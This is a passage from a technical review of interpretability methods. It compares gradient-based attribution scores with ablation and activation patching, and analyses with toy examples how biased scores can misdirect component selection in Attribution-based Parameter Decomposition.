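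Zhang and Wang also recommend flagging components for which the size of the correction, relative to the first-order estimate, exceeds 0.3. This ratio is about 4 for the saturated component, so the test would flag it, although the correction cannot fix its estimate. The test would miss column 2, which has a ratio of 0 and a score 16 times too high. Their error bounds assume smooth functions, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner. For large changes, they split the path into $K$ pieces and correct each piece separately, which makes their bound on the remaining error shrink in proportion to $1/K^2$.

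Calculations can show that these errors are possible and how large they are for given numbers, but not how often they occur in real networks. Their frequency depends on how many units are saturated or near a threshold on ordinary inputs, how often components duplicate one another, and whether the components in a decomposition differ much in depth. Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation among the parts of a 12-billion-parameter language model that attribution patching had ranked too low. But estimating how common such errors are requires ablating large numbers of components in trained networks.

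## Comparisons with ablation in trained networks

Several research groups have scored the same parts of a trained network once from gradients and once by intervening, and compared the results. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to none, and tends to be better for attention heads than for other parts of a transformer. Gradient scores also work better for choosing which set of parts to keep than for measuring how much each part matters alone.

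Most of these studies use activation patching rather than deleting components. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, copies in a component's activation from a second, contrasting prompt, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient. Studies usually compare the two sets of scores with a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the components, as top-k selection does, while a Pearson correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores.

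### Reversing and sorting lists

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP block (which processes each position separately) in each of its four layers. The training lists had three to seven numbers and the test lists eight to eleven. For each random seed, which fixes a model's starting weights, Ye looked for a test length at which the model got between 20 and 75 per cent of lists right. The effect of removing a component is hard to measure in a model that nearly always succeeds or fails.

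The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient over a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. The ablation score was the drop in accuracy when the component's average output replaced its actual output. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over nine seeds on reversal, but only 0.27 over ten seeds on sorting, where correlations for individual seeds ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave mean correlations of 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting, so the choice of replacement does not explain the gap between the tasks.

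The errors on sorting depended on a head's depth. Ye called a head overrated if its gradient rank was at least six places above its ablation rank, and underrated if it was at least six places below. Of the 40 second-layer heads in the ten sorting models, 21 were overrated and one was underrated. In the last layer, 17 were underrated and none was overrated. The average gradient was also more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. Selecting heads by gradient size would therefore favour early heads consistently across models.

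Ye then removed the overrated components together. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them jointly lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that single ablations predict, but the figure compares the joint drop with the average single drop, not the sum of the single drops. Ye's counts come to 35 overrated heads on sorting, or an average of 3.5 per seed. If each joint test removed about 3.5 heads, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would still be about four times as large.

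It also makes the word "overrated" doubtful. When Ye removed the top two components of each class from the sorting models, performance fell by 25.4 points for the overrated pair and only 13.9 for the underrated pair. The high gradient scores may have been a better guide to the group's importance than the single ablations. On reversal, removing the underrated pair did have the larger effect, at 36.4 points against 10.1. Ye hypothesises that several early heads do the same work and compensate for each other. Redundancy does not always raise gradient scores, though, since both redundant components scored zero in the capped sum $\min(1,a+b)$.

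These correlations don't directly test the score in APD, because Ye measured the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the component. Ye's measure ranks a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 above a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1 (5 against 1), while attribution ranks it below (0.05 against 2). Ye also took the gradient from the loss but scored ablations by exact-match accuracy, which counts a whole list as wrong if one number is wrong. Either mismatch could lower the correlation even if the Taylor estimate were accurate.

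### Pretrained language models

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, also scored components by gradient size, but in pretrained Qwen and Llama transformers. They bypassed one whole layer at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. The rank correlation between gradient size and the increase in loss averaged 0.47. Bypassing layers near the input raised the loss most, so Ye's finding that gradients overrate early components may not apply to these models.

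Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they calculated the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects. This error was 7.4 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on comparing two-digit numbers and 68.7 per cent for Pythia-410M on recalling facts.

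Zhang and Wang report pairwise rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 for the order of attention heads, which means that about 68 to 86 per cent of pairs were in the right order. The highest correlation came from Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the error on the top five heads was 52 per cent, so the estimates can be badly wrong in size even when the order is mostly right. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for working out who receives an object in a sentence. On the number-comparison task, its top five heads overlapped with the true top five by only 70 per cent.

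Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as the neuron changed. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting for the neuron's own curvature raised the errors above 750 per cent. One therefore cannot judge how wrong a score is from the component alone. Their warning test, which uses the curvature of the whole network, flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half in Pythia-410M, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

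### Attention outputs and MLP outputs

How closely attribution patching matches activation patching depends heavily on the type of component. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The second prompt of each pair swapped the two names. They scored the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

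They also tested their own modified estimate, relevance patching (RelP). Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching to two decimal places, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
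| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Plain gradients do very well on attention outputs in most of these models but are useless on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large. A few large values can dominate a Pearson correlation, so one badly misjudged block may account for much of a low correlation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do single out the first MLP block of GPT-2 small as a place where the estimate fails.

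RelP keeps the single backward pass but changes the slope at certain steps. Many language models use the GELU function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the slope becomes $\Phi(x)$, which is exactly the average slope between 0 and $x$. At $x=-1$, the input's contribution relative to zero is −0.159. The true slope there is −0.083, and multiplying it by −1 gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. RelP's slope of 0.159 gives the correct −0.159. This estimate is no longer exact when patching replaces the activation with a nonzero value, or when several such steps follow one another.

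Other rules hold the scaling factor in normalisation layers constant and halve the gradient where the network multiplies two signals, much like the remedy that Edin and colleagues proposed for attention. The gain over attribution patching is largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. However, users must choose suitable rules for each type of model. Even with suitable rules, the correlations for Qwen2-7B stay between 0.55 and 0.62.

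A correction that helps with one goal can also hurt another. Edin and colleagues designed their method for finding circuits. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate how much each component matters, it was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, the error rose from 18 to 55 per cent.

### Errors that do not average out

An estimate may be wrong on every prompt and still be right on average, provided its errors are as often too high as too low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, looked at whether this happens. For component $i$ on prompt $p$, write the error as

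$$e_{pi}=\Delta_{pi}-g_{pi}$$

where $\Delta_{pi}$ is the measured effect and $g_{pi}$ the gradient estimate. Averaging over many prompts removes the part of $e_{pi}$ that varies around zero. Whatever average error remains is the systematic bias of that component.

In an illustration on GPT-2, a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and the errors were consistently biased away from zero. Four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error.

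Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test on attention heads in two Qwen models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured each head's exact errors on some prompts, then added the average error to that head's estimates on other prompts. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in the average scores by 75 to 79 per cent. Each head's correction was the same for every prompt, so most of the error in the uncorrected averages must have been a consistent bias specific to each head.

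The estimates for many components also err in the same direction on a single prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues measured a sample of neurons exactly and shifted the estimates for all the others by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, depending on the task, compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates.

Shifting all scores by the same amount preserves their signed order but can change their order by magnitude. If two components score 0.10 and −0.12, the second has the larger magnitude. Adding 0.05 to both gives 0.15 and −0.07, so the first now has the larger magnitude. APD is sensitive to this because it squares its estimates before ranking them. Biases that differ between components can change the ranking with or without squaring.

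### Finding whole circuits

Gradients look much better in tests of whole circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them (edges), that carries out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Each method scores every edge. The benchmark then keeps the top-scoring share, from 0.1 to 100 per cent, and sets the other edges to the values they would have on a contrasting prompt. This resembles a sparse forward pass in APD, which keeps the top-scoring parts and switches off the rest.

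The benchmark compares outputs by the gap $m$ between the scores of the right answer and the answer to the contrasting prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full network})-m(\text{empty})}$$

so 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full network's gap, and 0 means that it does no better than a network with every edge replaced. One of the benchmark's measures averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes. Lower is better. The table shows the three combinations of model and task for which exact patching of every edge was affordable.

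| How the edges were scored | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Over all 11 combinations, attribution patching on edges scored between 0.01 and 0.18, while random scores gave 0.68 to 0.75. Integrated gradients were best on average, but plain attribution patching matched or beat them on several tasks. Attribution patching did far worse on whole nodes than on edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is because keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the limit on edges.

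Oddly, exact patching did worse on Qwen than its own approximation, attribution patching. The gap was just as wide in a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could measure how often a true edge outranked a false one. The true edge ranked higher 73 per cent of the time with attribution patching, 44 per cent with random scoring and 28 per cent with exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. They add that it measures each edge alone, while the benchmark replaces many edges at once.

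The same split appears in older work. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced attribution patching for edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and found that it beat an earlier circuit finder that tests edges by actually patching them. Yet Mueller and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that the gradient method estimates individual effects poorly. The two findings are compatible, because finding a circuit requires only that the important edges score above the cut-off.

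Later entries confirm that gradient-style scores work for circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results on the same benchmark for RelP, applied to edges between large modules. By September 2026, however, a learned method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the public ranking. It trains one score per component. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ components, replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits that raise performance, the method scored 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

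Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, their method's expected scores equal a version of integrated gradients. Any later improvement comes from further steps, each of which runs the network with components partly or wholly replaced. Integrated gradients remain competitive at picking very small circuits that still give the right answer. The method's rankings clearly disagreed with those of the weaker gradient methods for MLP blocks but not for attention heads, which fits the RelP results.

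### Repairs for missed components

Kramár and colleagues trace the first-order estimate for activations to Molchanov and colleagues (2017), among others. Molchanov and colleagues used it in pruning to decide which feature maps to remove from image-recognition networks.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by their estimated importance and then patch them one by one from the top, which exposes any that scored too high. A component that scored too low may never be checked, so they concentrate on false negatives. Exhaustive patching is infeasible at scale, since a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching was the best of the fast methods they compared, even without their modifications.

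An attention head scores positions by comparing "queries" with "keys". Where the softmax is saturated, the gradient with respect to either is close to zero, even if patching it would move the attention elsewhere. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement on the attention components they plotted.

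The other repair, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the earlier example, a component adds 1.00 directly and a later layer subtracts 0.95. If the gradient-based estimate of the subtraction is 1.00, the attribution is zero. In a four-layer network, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking any other layer gives zero. GradDrop divides the total by the number of layers minus one, which gives 0.33.

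The true effect is 0.05, so GradDrop replaces an underestimate with an overestimate. This is worthwhile when the scores are used as a filter, because a false positive adds one patching run. A training loop that acts on the scores without checking them would benefit less.

### Gradients in current use

OpenAI's interpretability team uses the estimate in much the same way. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the causes of bad behaviour among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, or latents, from a very large set. Their autoencoder typically has 2 million latents, so removing each in turn would take 2 million forward passes per prompt.

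They multiplied the slope of the loss along each latent's direction by the distance between the latent's current value and its average. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the average replaced the current value. They then compared the scores for good and bad answers to the same prompts. In one model, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference between the two scores and tested each by steering, which means adding or subtracting the latent's direction while the model generates text.

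Many of these latents changed the behaviour, more than among 100 latents chosen because their activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The latent with the highest attribution score also had the strongest effect when steering towards misalignment, with an increase of 53 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid, but they still used the classic version. They checked only latents from the two lists, so the check could expose false positives but not an important latent that scored low on both measures.

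### Ablation as a yardstick

All of these comparisons treat the intervention's result as the ground truth. That result shows how the output changes when a component is changed in a particular way and the rest of the network responds. It can be misleading about how much the component normally contributes, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported this kind of self-repair in language models, where another layer compensated when they ablated one attention layer.

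Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the output, and a later layer that normally adds nothing adds 0.7 when the component is removed. The ablation effect is 0.3. If the later layer responds only to large changes, its response does not affect the gradient, and the gradient estimate is 1.0. This estimate overstates the ablation effect but equals the component's contribution in a normal run. It also equals the effect of removing both the component and the later layer, which lowers the output by 1.0.

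Single ablations are correspondingly weak at predicting joint ones. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) measured this in ResNet50, an image-recognition network, by ablating random sets containing 5 per cent of its components. Predictions based on single ablations had a correlation of 0.34 with the measured results, the best of the existing methods compared. A new method, fitted to the outcomes of joint ablations, reached 0.65. APD depends on the effects of joint ablation because each sparse forward pass switches off most of the components at once. Gradient scores could perfectly match the effect of ablating each component alone and still lead to a poor choice of which components to keep active together.

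The result also depends on what replaces the removed component. In IOI, swapping two names leaves the grammar unchanged. A head that tracks grammar will have about the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has almost no effect, while setting it to zero might ruin the output. Mueller and colleagues scored edges for IOI in GPT-2 by attribution patching with three replacements. The distance from a perfect circuit was 0.03 with values from the contrasting prompt, 0.29 with average values and 0.30 with values optimised to do the least harm. Their final test always used the contrasting prompt, so it favoured scores from the same replacement. Zero is the natural replacement for parameter components, but few of these studies used it.

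Ye, like Abbes and colleagues, cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) as earlier evidence against gradient methods. In that paper, Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that seem to drive a prediction. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the map changed. Some kinds of map barely changed, so they could not have reflected what the network had learned. The paper did not compare scores for internal components with the effects of removing them.

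### From fixed activations to components in training

None of the comparisons above used parameter components of the kind that APD trains. Most scored activations, heads, layers or edges. Arora and colleagues also scored rows of weight matrices, but each row was a fixed difference between two finished models. Unlike a head or a neuron, a parameter component can span several layers, which adds the double counting that Euler's theorem describes. The evidence on heads, where gradients do best, may therefore overstate how well gradients would work on parameter components. On the other hand, a good parameter component might have simpler effects than an MLP block, which does many things at once, so gradients might estimate its importance better.

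The networks in these studies had also finished training. The researchers only computed the scores and compared them with interventions, so an error in a score had no effect on the network. In APD, the scores determine which components the next update changes, and the changed components then receive new scores.

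## How a biased ranking misdirects training

Whether errors in the scores distort the components themselves depends on how the training loop uses the scores and whether the errors cancel over many steps.

### One training step

Each step takes a batch of inputs, 2,048 in most of Braun and colleagues' experiments. APD first runs the target model on these inputs, stores the outputs and computes the gradient score $A_c(x)$ of every component $c$ on every input $x$.

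APD then applies top-k selection to the batch as a whole. It pools the scores from all inputs and keeps the largest, so $k$ is only the average number of components per input. The toy model with 130 components used $k=1.28$, which kept 2,621 of the 266,240 component-input pairs. An input to that model has one active feature on average but can have none or several, and pooling lets the number of components vary accordingly. But if a saturated softmax shrinks every score on one input, that input may get no components, because pooling selects components for inputs with larger scores instead.

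Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if component $c$ has a place on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. The sparse forward pass runs the network with only the selected components, so its weights are

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c} s_c(x)\,P_c$$

An optimiser then adjusts the components to reduce a weighted sum of three losses, $\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{min}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}$. The faithfulness loss is the squared distance between the target model's weights and the sum of all the components:

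$$\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}=\Big\|\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2$$

The minimality loss is the distance $D$ between the target model's output and the output of the sparse forward pass, for example the squared error:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{min}}(x)=D\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big)$$

The simplicity loss applies only to selected components and keeps their matrices low in rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values $\lambda$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. APD penalises a power of each singular value, in every layer $l$:

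$$\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The exponent $p$ was 0.9 or 1 in the main toy models. In some runs, Braun and colleagues also trained the sparse forward pass to match the target model's internal activations. If only the outputs had to match, the components might produce them through a different computation. They considered this a particular risk because the attributions are imperfect.

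### How selection shapes the components

The minimality loss depends on a component only through the sum $\kappa(x)$. If we train each component's weights directly, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{min}}}{\partial P_c}=s_c(x)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial\kappa}$$

On a given input, every selected component therefore gets the same push, and every other component gets none. The faithfulness loss pushes all components equally too. Components come to do different jobs because they start from different weights, because APD selects them on different inputs, and because the simplicity loss acts on each one separately. (APD stores its components as products of smaller factors, so in practice the push also depends on a component's present shape.)

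No gradient passes through $s_c(x)$, which is always 0 or 1. The update improves the selected components on the current task, but it contains no information about whether other components would have done better.

Braun and colleagues expect this training to raise the selected components' scores on the same inputs. Lee Sharkey, who helped create APD, described the effect in a podcast interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Two components that respond to the same feature are unlikely to respond equally. The stronger one is selected, and the update gives it a higher attribution the next time the feature appears.

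For example, suppose the target model has a single weight of 2, the input is 1, and two components hold 1.1 and 0.9 of that weight. The gradient is 1, so these are also their scores. If only one component can run, the first is selected and outputs 1.1, while the target model outputs 2. If both losses have a coefficient of 1 and each step moves the weights by a tenth of the gradient, the first step raises the first component to 1.28. The total now exceeds 2, so the faithfulness loss pushes both components down. In the second step, the second component falls to 0.86, but the first rises to 1.39 because the other loss pushes it up more strongly. The components end at 2 and 0.

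This is the intended outcome, since one component now does the whole job. An error in the scores that gave the place to the other component would have done no harm here, because the two were interchangeable. But the same process will also entrench a component that already has a different job. A component that loses its place on every input gets no further training from the minimality loss and may never recover. Braun and colleagues used 130 components for the model with 100 jobs because components often "die" in training, meaning that they are no longer selected on any input.

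### The argument against gradient scores

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against gradient scores because training relies on them to choose which components are active. If the attributions are wrong, the wrong components become active, and training teaches them to reproduce what the target model does on that input. Systematic errors in the attributions therefore lead to systematic biases in the training gradients, which they write can be "catastrophic when trying to hit a very particular target in parameter space".

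They offer this as one of four likely reasons why SPD was more robust than APD. They support it with a short verbal argument, but no derivation or experiment that changes only the scores. The argument holds only if an error in a score is large enough to change which components are selected, and the changed selections keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the loss for a single weight $w$ is $\tfrac m2(w-w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value and the curvature $m$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The exact gradient is $m(w-w^*)$. Let each training step add two errors to it, a constant $b$ and a random number $n$ that averages zero:

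$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\gamma\,\big[m(w-w^*)+b+n\big]$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how far each update moves the weight. On average the weight stops moving when $m(w-w^*)+b=0$, which happens at

$$w=w^*-\frac bm$$

With $b=0.05$ and $m=0.01$, the weight settles 5 units from the best value. The step size does not appear in the formula, so smaller steps do not bring it closer.

Random errors of the same size do much less damage. If $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 and $b$ is zero, the weight fluctuates around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.11 at a step size of 0.1, and of 0.035 at a step size of 0.01. Averaging over a batch of 2,048 independent inputs would make the random error about 45 times smaller but leave a constant error unchanged. A constant error of 0.05 could arise in APD if a component is wrongly selected on one input in twenty and each of these inputs pushes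 one of its weights with a force of 1.

The displacement is largest where the loss is flattest, since halving $m$ doubles $b/m$. The faithfulness loss is completely flat when weight moves from one component to another, because the sum doesn't change. Only the other two losses can determine how the weights divide among components, and both depend on the selection.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, bound how far the final loss can exceed its minimum when training with both kinds of error, for a class of losses that includes this one. The bound has a noise term, which shrinks with the step size, and a bias term, which for a constant error is $b^2/2m$ whatever the step size. In the example, $b^2/2m$ is 0.125, exactly the loss at a distance of 5 units, so the bound cannot be tightened here. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*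 (2026) solves a similar recursion for one particular biased gradient estimate and finds that the influence of the starting weights fades while the expected weights converge to a point other than the minimum.

With the quadratic loss, there is still a point where the weight can settle, because the gradient grows with distance from the minimum until it cancels the error. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example with no such point. Their loss is curved near zero but linear further out, so its slope never exceeds 1. If a constant error subtracts 2 from the gradient, the result is negative everywhere and the weight grows forever, at any step size.

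### When bias is harmless

Some biased gradients still lead to the exact minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich show that this happens if the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by a fixed factor, because the bias then vanishes wherever the true gradient does. Their example, a form of top-k selection, keeps only the $k$ largest of the gradient's $d$ entries. It converges but may need about $d/k$ times as many steps.

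The same selection can fail when several machines apply it separately. In an example from *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (2020), three machines have different losses over three shared weights. When all the weights are 1, the first machine's gradient is −5.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the other two have the −5.5 in the second and third positions. The full average is about 1.17 in every position, so training should lower the weights. But if each machine sends only its largest entry, the average is about −1.83 in every position and training raises them. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) shows that each step multiplies the weights by $1+11\eta/6$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so they grow exponentially. It also reports that the divergence stops with error feedback, in which each machine stores whatever it left out and adds it to a later message.

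Selecting gradient entries is only an analogy for APD, which selects components. But APD's selection also favours large values on individual inputs, and APD has nothing like error feedback to make up for the training a component misses when it isn't selected.

Other convergence results require the bias to fade. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) assumes that the bias vanishes in expectation. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) allows a lasting bias, but guarantees only that training comes within a certain distance of a stationary point. APD used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) studies related optimisers. In its experiment, a bias that shrank as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of steps so far, did not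 slow convergence, but the effect of a constant bias persisted.

The errors in APD's scores do not necessarily shrink as the decomposition improves. A component that saturates a sigmoid still scores far too low when every component is exactly right, because the error comes from the target model's nonlinearity. Near a correct decomposition, the bias in training is therefore exactly zero if no error moves a component across the cut-off, and otherwise it persists.

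Noise can also turn into bias. In *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study analogue chips that store a weight as an electrical conductance and change it with pulses. Upward and downward pulses often have unequal effects. If an upward pulse achieves 0.8 of the requested change and a downward one 1.2, random requests of +1 and −1 that average zero still move the weight by an average of −0.2 per step. Wu and colleagues prove that training then behaves as if the loss had an extra penalty, which draws the weights towards the point where the two responses are equal.

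Top-k selection can similarly bias training when scores are right on average but close together. Suppose two components with true scores of 0.20 and 0.18 compete for one place, and each measured score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weaker component is selected 39 per cent of the time, and then trains on inputs that should have gone to the stronger one.

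### A stable but wrong decomposition

A wrong selection can be self-sustaining. Take a constructed model with two weights, $u=1$ and $v=1$, and two outputs:

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\,x_1-0.29),\qquad f_2=v\,x_2$$

The correct decomposition puts $u$ in component A and $v$ in component B. The batch has two inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0.31,0.2)$. On the first, only A contributes to the output. On the second, A's signal is just above the threshold, and B contributes most of the output, with 0.2 compared to A's 0.02.

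| Input | Component | Score from gradients | Score from actual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 0.707 | 0.502 |
| (1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 |
| (0.31, 0.2) | A | 0.219 | 0.014 |
| (0.31, 0.2) | B | 0.141 | 0.141 |

With $k=1$, the batch has two places. Ranking by gradient scores gives both to A, while ranking by ablation scores would give B the place on the second input. The gradient score overstates A's importance on that input by a factor of about 15 because it doesn't account for the threshold just below A's signal.

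If training starts from the correct decomposition, without the simplicity loss for now, the sparse forward pass on the second input contains only A. It outputs 0.02 and 0, when it should output 0.02 and 0.2. The minimality loss therefore adds some of $v$ to A, and the faithfulness loss removes the same amount from B. This continues until A holds both weights and B is empty. By then, A's score on the second input has risen from 0.219 to 0.261, and B's has fallen to zero.

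The final state is a stable optimum, with the faithfulness and minimality losses both at zero. If some disturbance returned a fifth of $v$ to B, A would still score 0.247 against B's 0.028, and training would move the weight back. Yet the decomposition has failed, since one component now does two unrelated jobs and the other does nothing.

The simplicity loss counteracts this, because A now has rank 2. Suppose its exponent $p$ is 1 and its coefficient is one hundredth of the minimality loss's. If $v_A$ is A's share of $v$, the part of the average loss that depends on $v_A$ is

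$$\tfrac12\cdot0.04\,(1-v_A)^2+0.01\,v_A$$

This is lowest at $v_A=0.75$, so A still performs three quarters of B's function. The total loss there is about 0.019. The correct decomposition with the correct selection has a lower loss, about 0.010, but training cannot reach it because it only follows the slope of the loss for the selection determined by the scores. With a simplicity coefficient at least four times as large, $v$ stays in B. Even then, B is never selected, and the sparse forward pass still gives the wrong output on the second input.

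### A case with no stable optimum

In the last example, training A raised its score, as Braun and colleagues expect. Saturation can reverse that effect. For example, a component might supply the only input, a strength $w$, to a sigmoid $\sigma$. Its gradient score is then $w$ times the sigmoid's slope at $w$, and in this example it needs a score of at least 0.15 to get a place. When it has a place, training pulls $w$ towards 4, the strength that best reproduces the target output. Otherwise, the other losses pull $w$ towards 1.

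| Strength $w$ | Gradient score | Resulting pull | Ablation effect | Resulting pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | up | 0.231 | up |
| 2 | 0.210 | up | 0.381 | up |
| 3 | 0.136 | down | 0.453 | up |
| 4 | 0.071 | down | 0.482 | none |

Under gradient selection, $w$ cannot settle at either 4 or 1. At 4, the component's score is too low for it to be selected, so $w$ drifts down. At 1, the score is high enough, so training drives $w$ up. The score crosses the selection threshold of 0.15 at about $w = 2.82$, and training pushes $w$ towards that value from both sides.

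If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the current goal, $w$ never settles, even without random noise, and ends up moving between about 2.63 and 2.93. Smaller steps narrow the range, to between 2.80 and 2.83 for steps of a hundredth, but $w$ still moves around a strength that is wrong for both goals. Over a long run, the component has a place on about 61 per cent of steps.

Selecting components by their true ablation effect, $\sigma(w)-0.5$, removes the problem without changing the threshold. The effect keeps growing with $w$ and exceeds the threshold of 0.15 when $w$ is above 0.62. A component that starts below 0.62 drifts towards 1 and is selected once it crosses 0.62. Training then pulls it to 4, where it stays.

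This cycle occurs only if the gradients come from the component model, whose slope changes with $w$. Sharkey described APD's first forward pass roughly this way, as a run with the sum of the components. But APD normally takes its gradients from the target model. If the target model has a strength of 4, its slope is fixed at 0.0177 and the score is $0.0177w$. The score reaches 0.15 only at a strength of 8.5, so the saturated component is never selected and its strength settles at 1, which is stable but wrong.

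Even with the component model's gradients, a full decomposition could prevent the cycle, because the slope then depends on everything that feeds into the sigmoid rather than on one component. Once the faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the components close to the target weights, the slope hardly changes, so such a cycle is most likely early in training or when the faithfulness loss is weak. The fixed threshold is also a simplification, since in APD the score a component needs to be selected depends on all the other scores in the batch.

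### Jumps caused by hard selection

Bushnaq and colleagues give a separate reason to distrust top-k selection: its discontinuities tend to make training unstable. Even if every score is exact, the loss can jump when two components swap places. Suppose three components add 1, −1 and 0.5 to an output, for a total of 0.5, and only one can be kept. The first two have equal scores because squaring removes the sign. Keeping the first gives an output of 1 and a squared error of 0.25, while keeping the second gives an output of −1 and a squared error of 2.25. A tiny change in either component can therefore multiply the error by nine.

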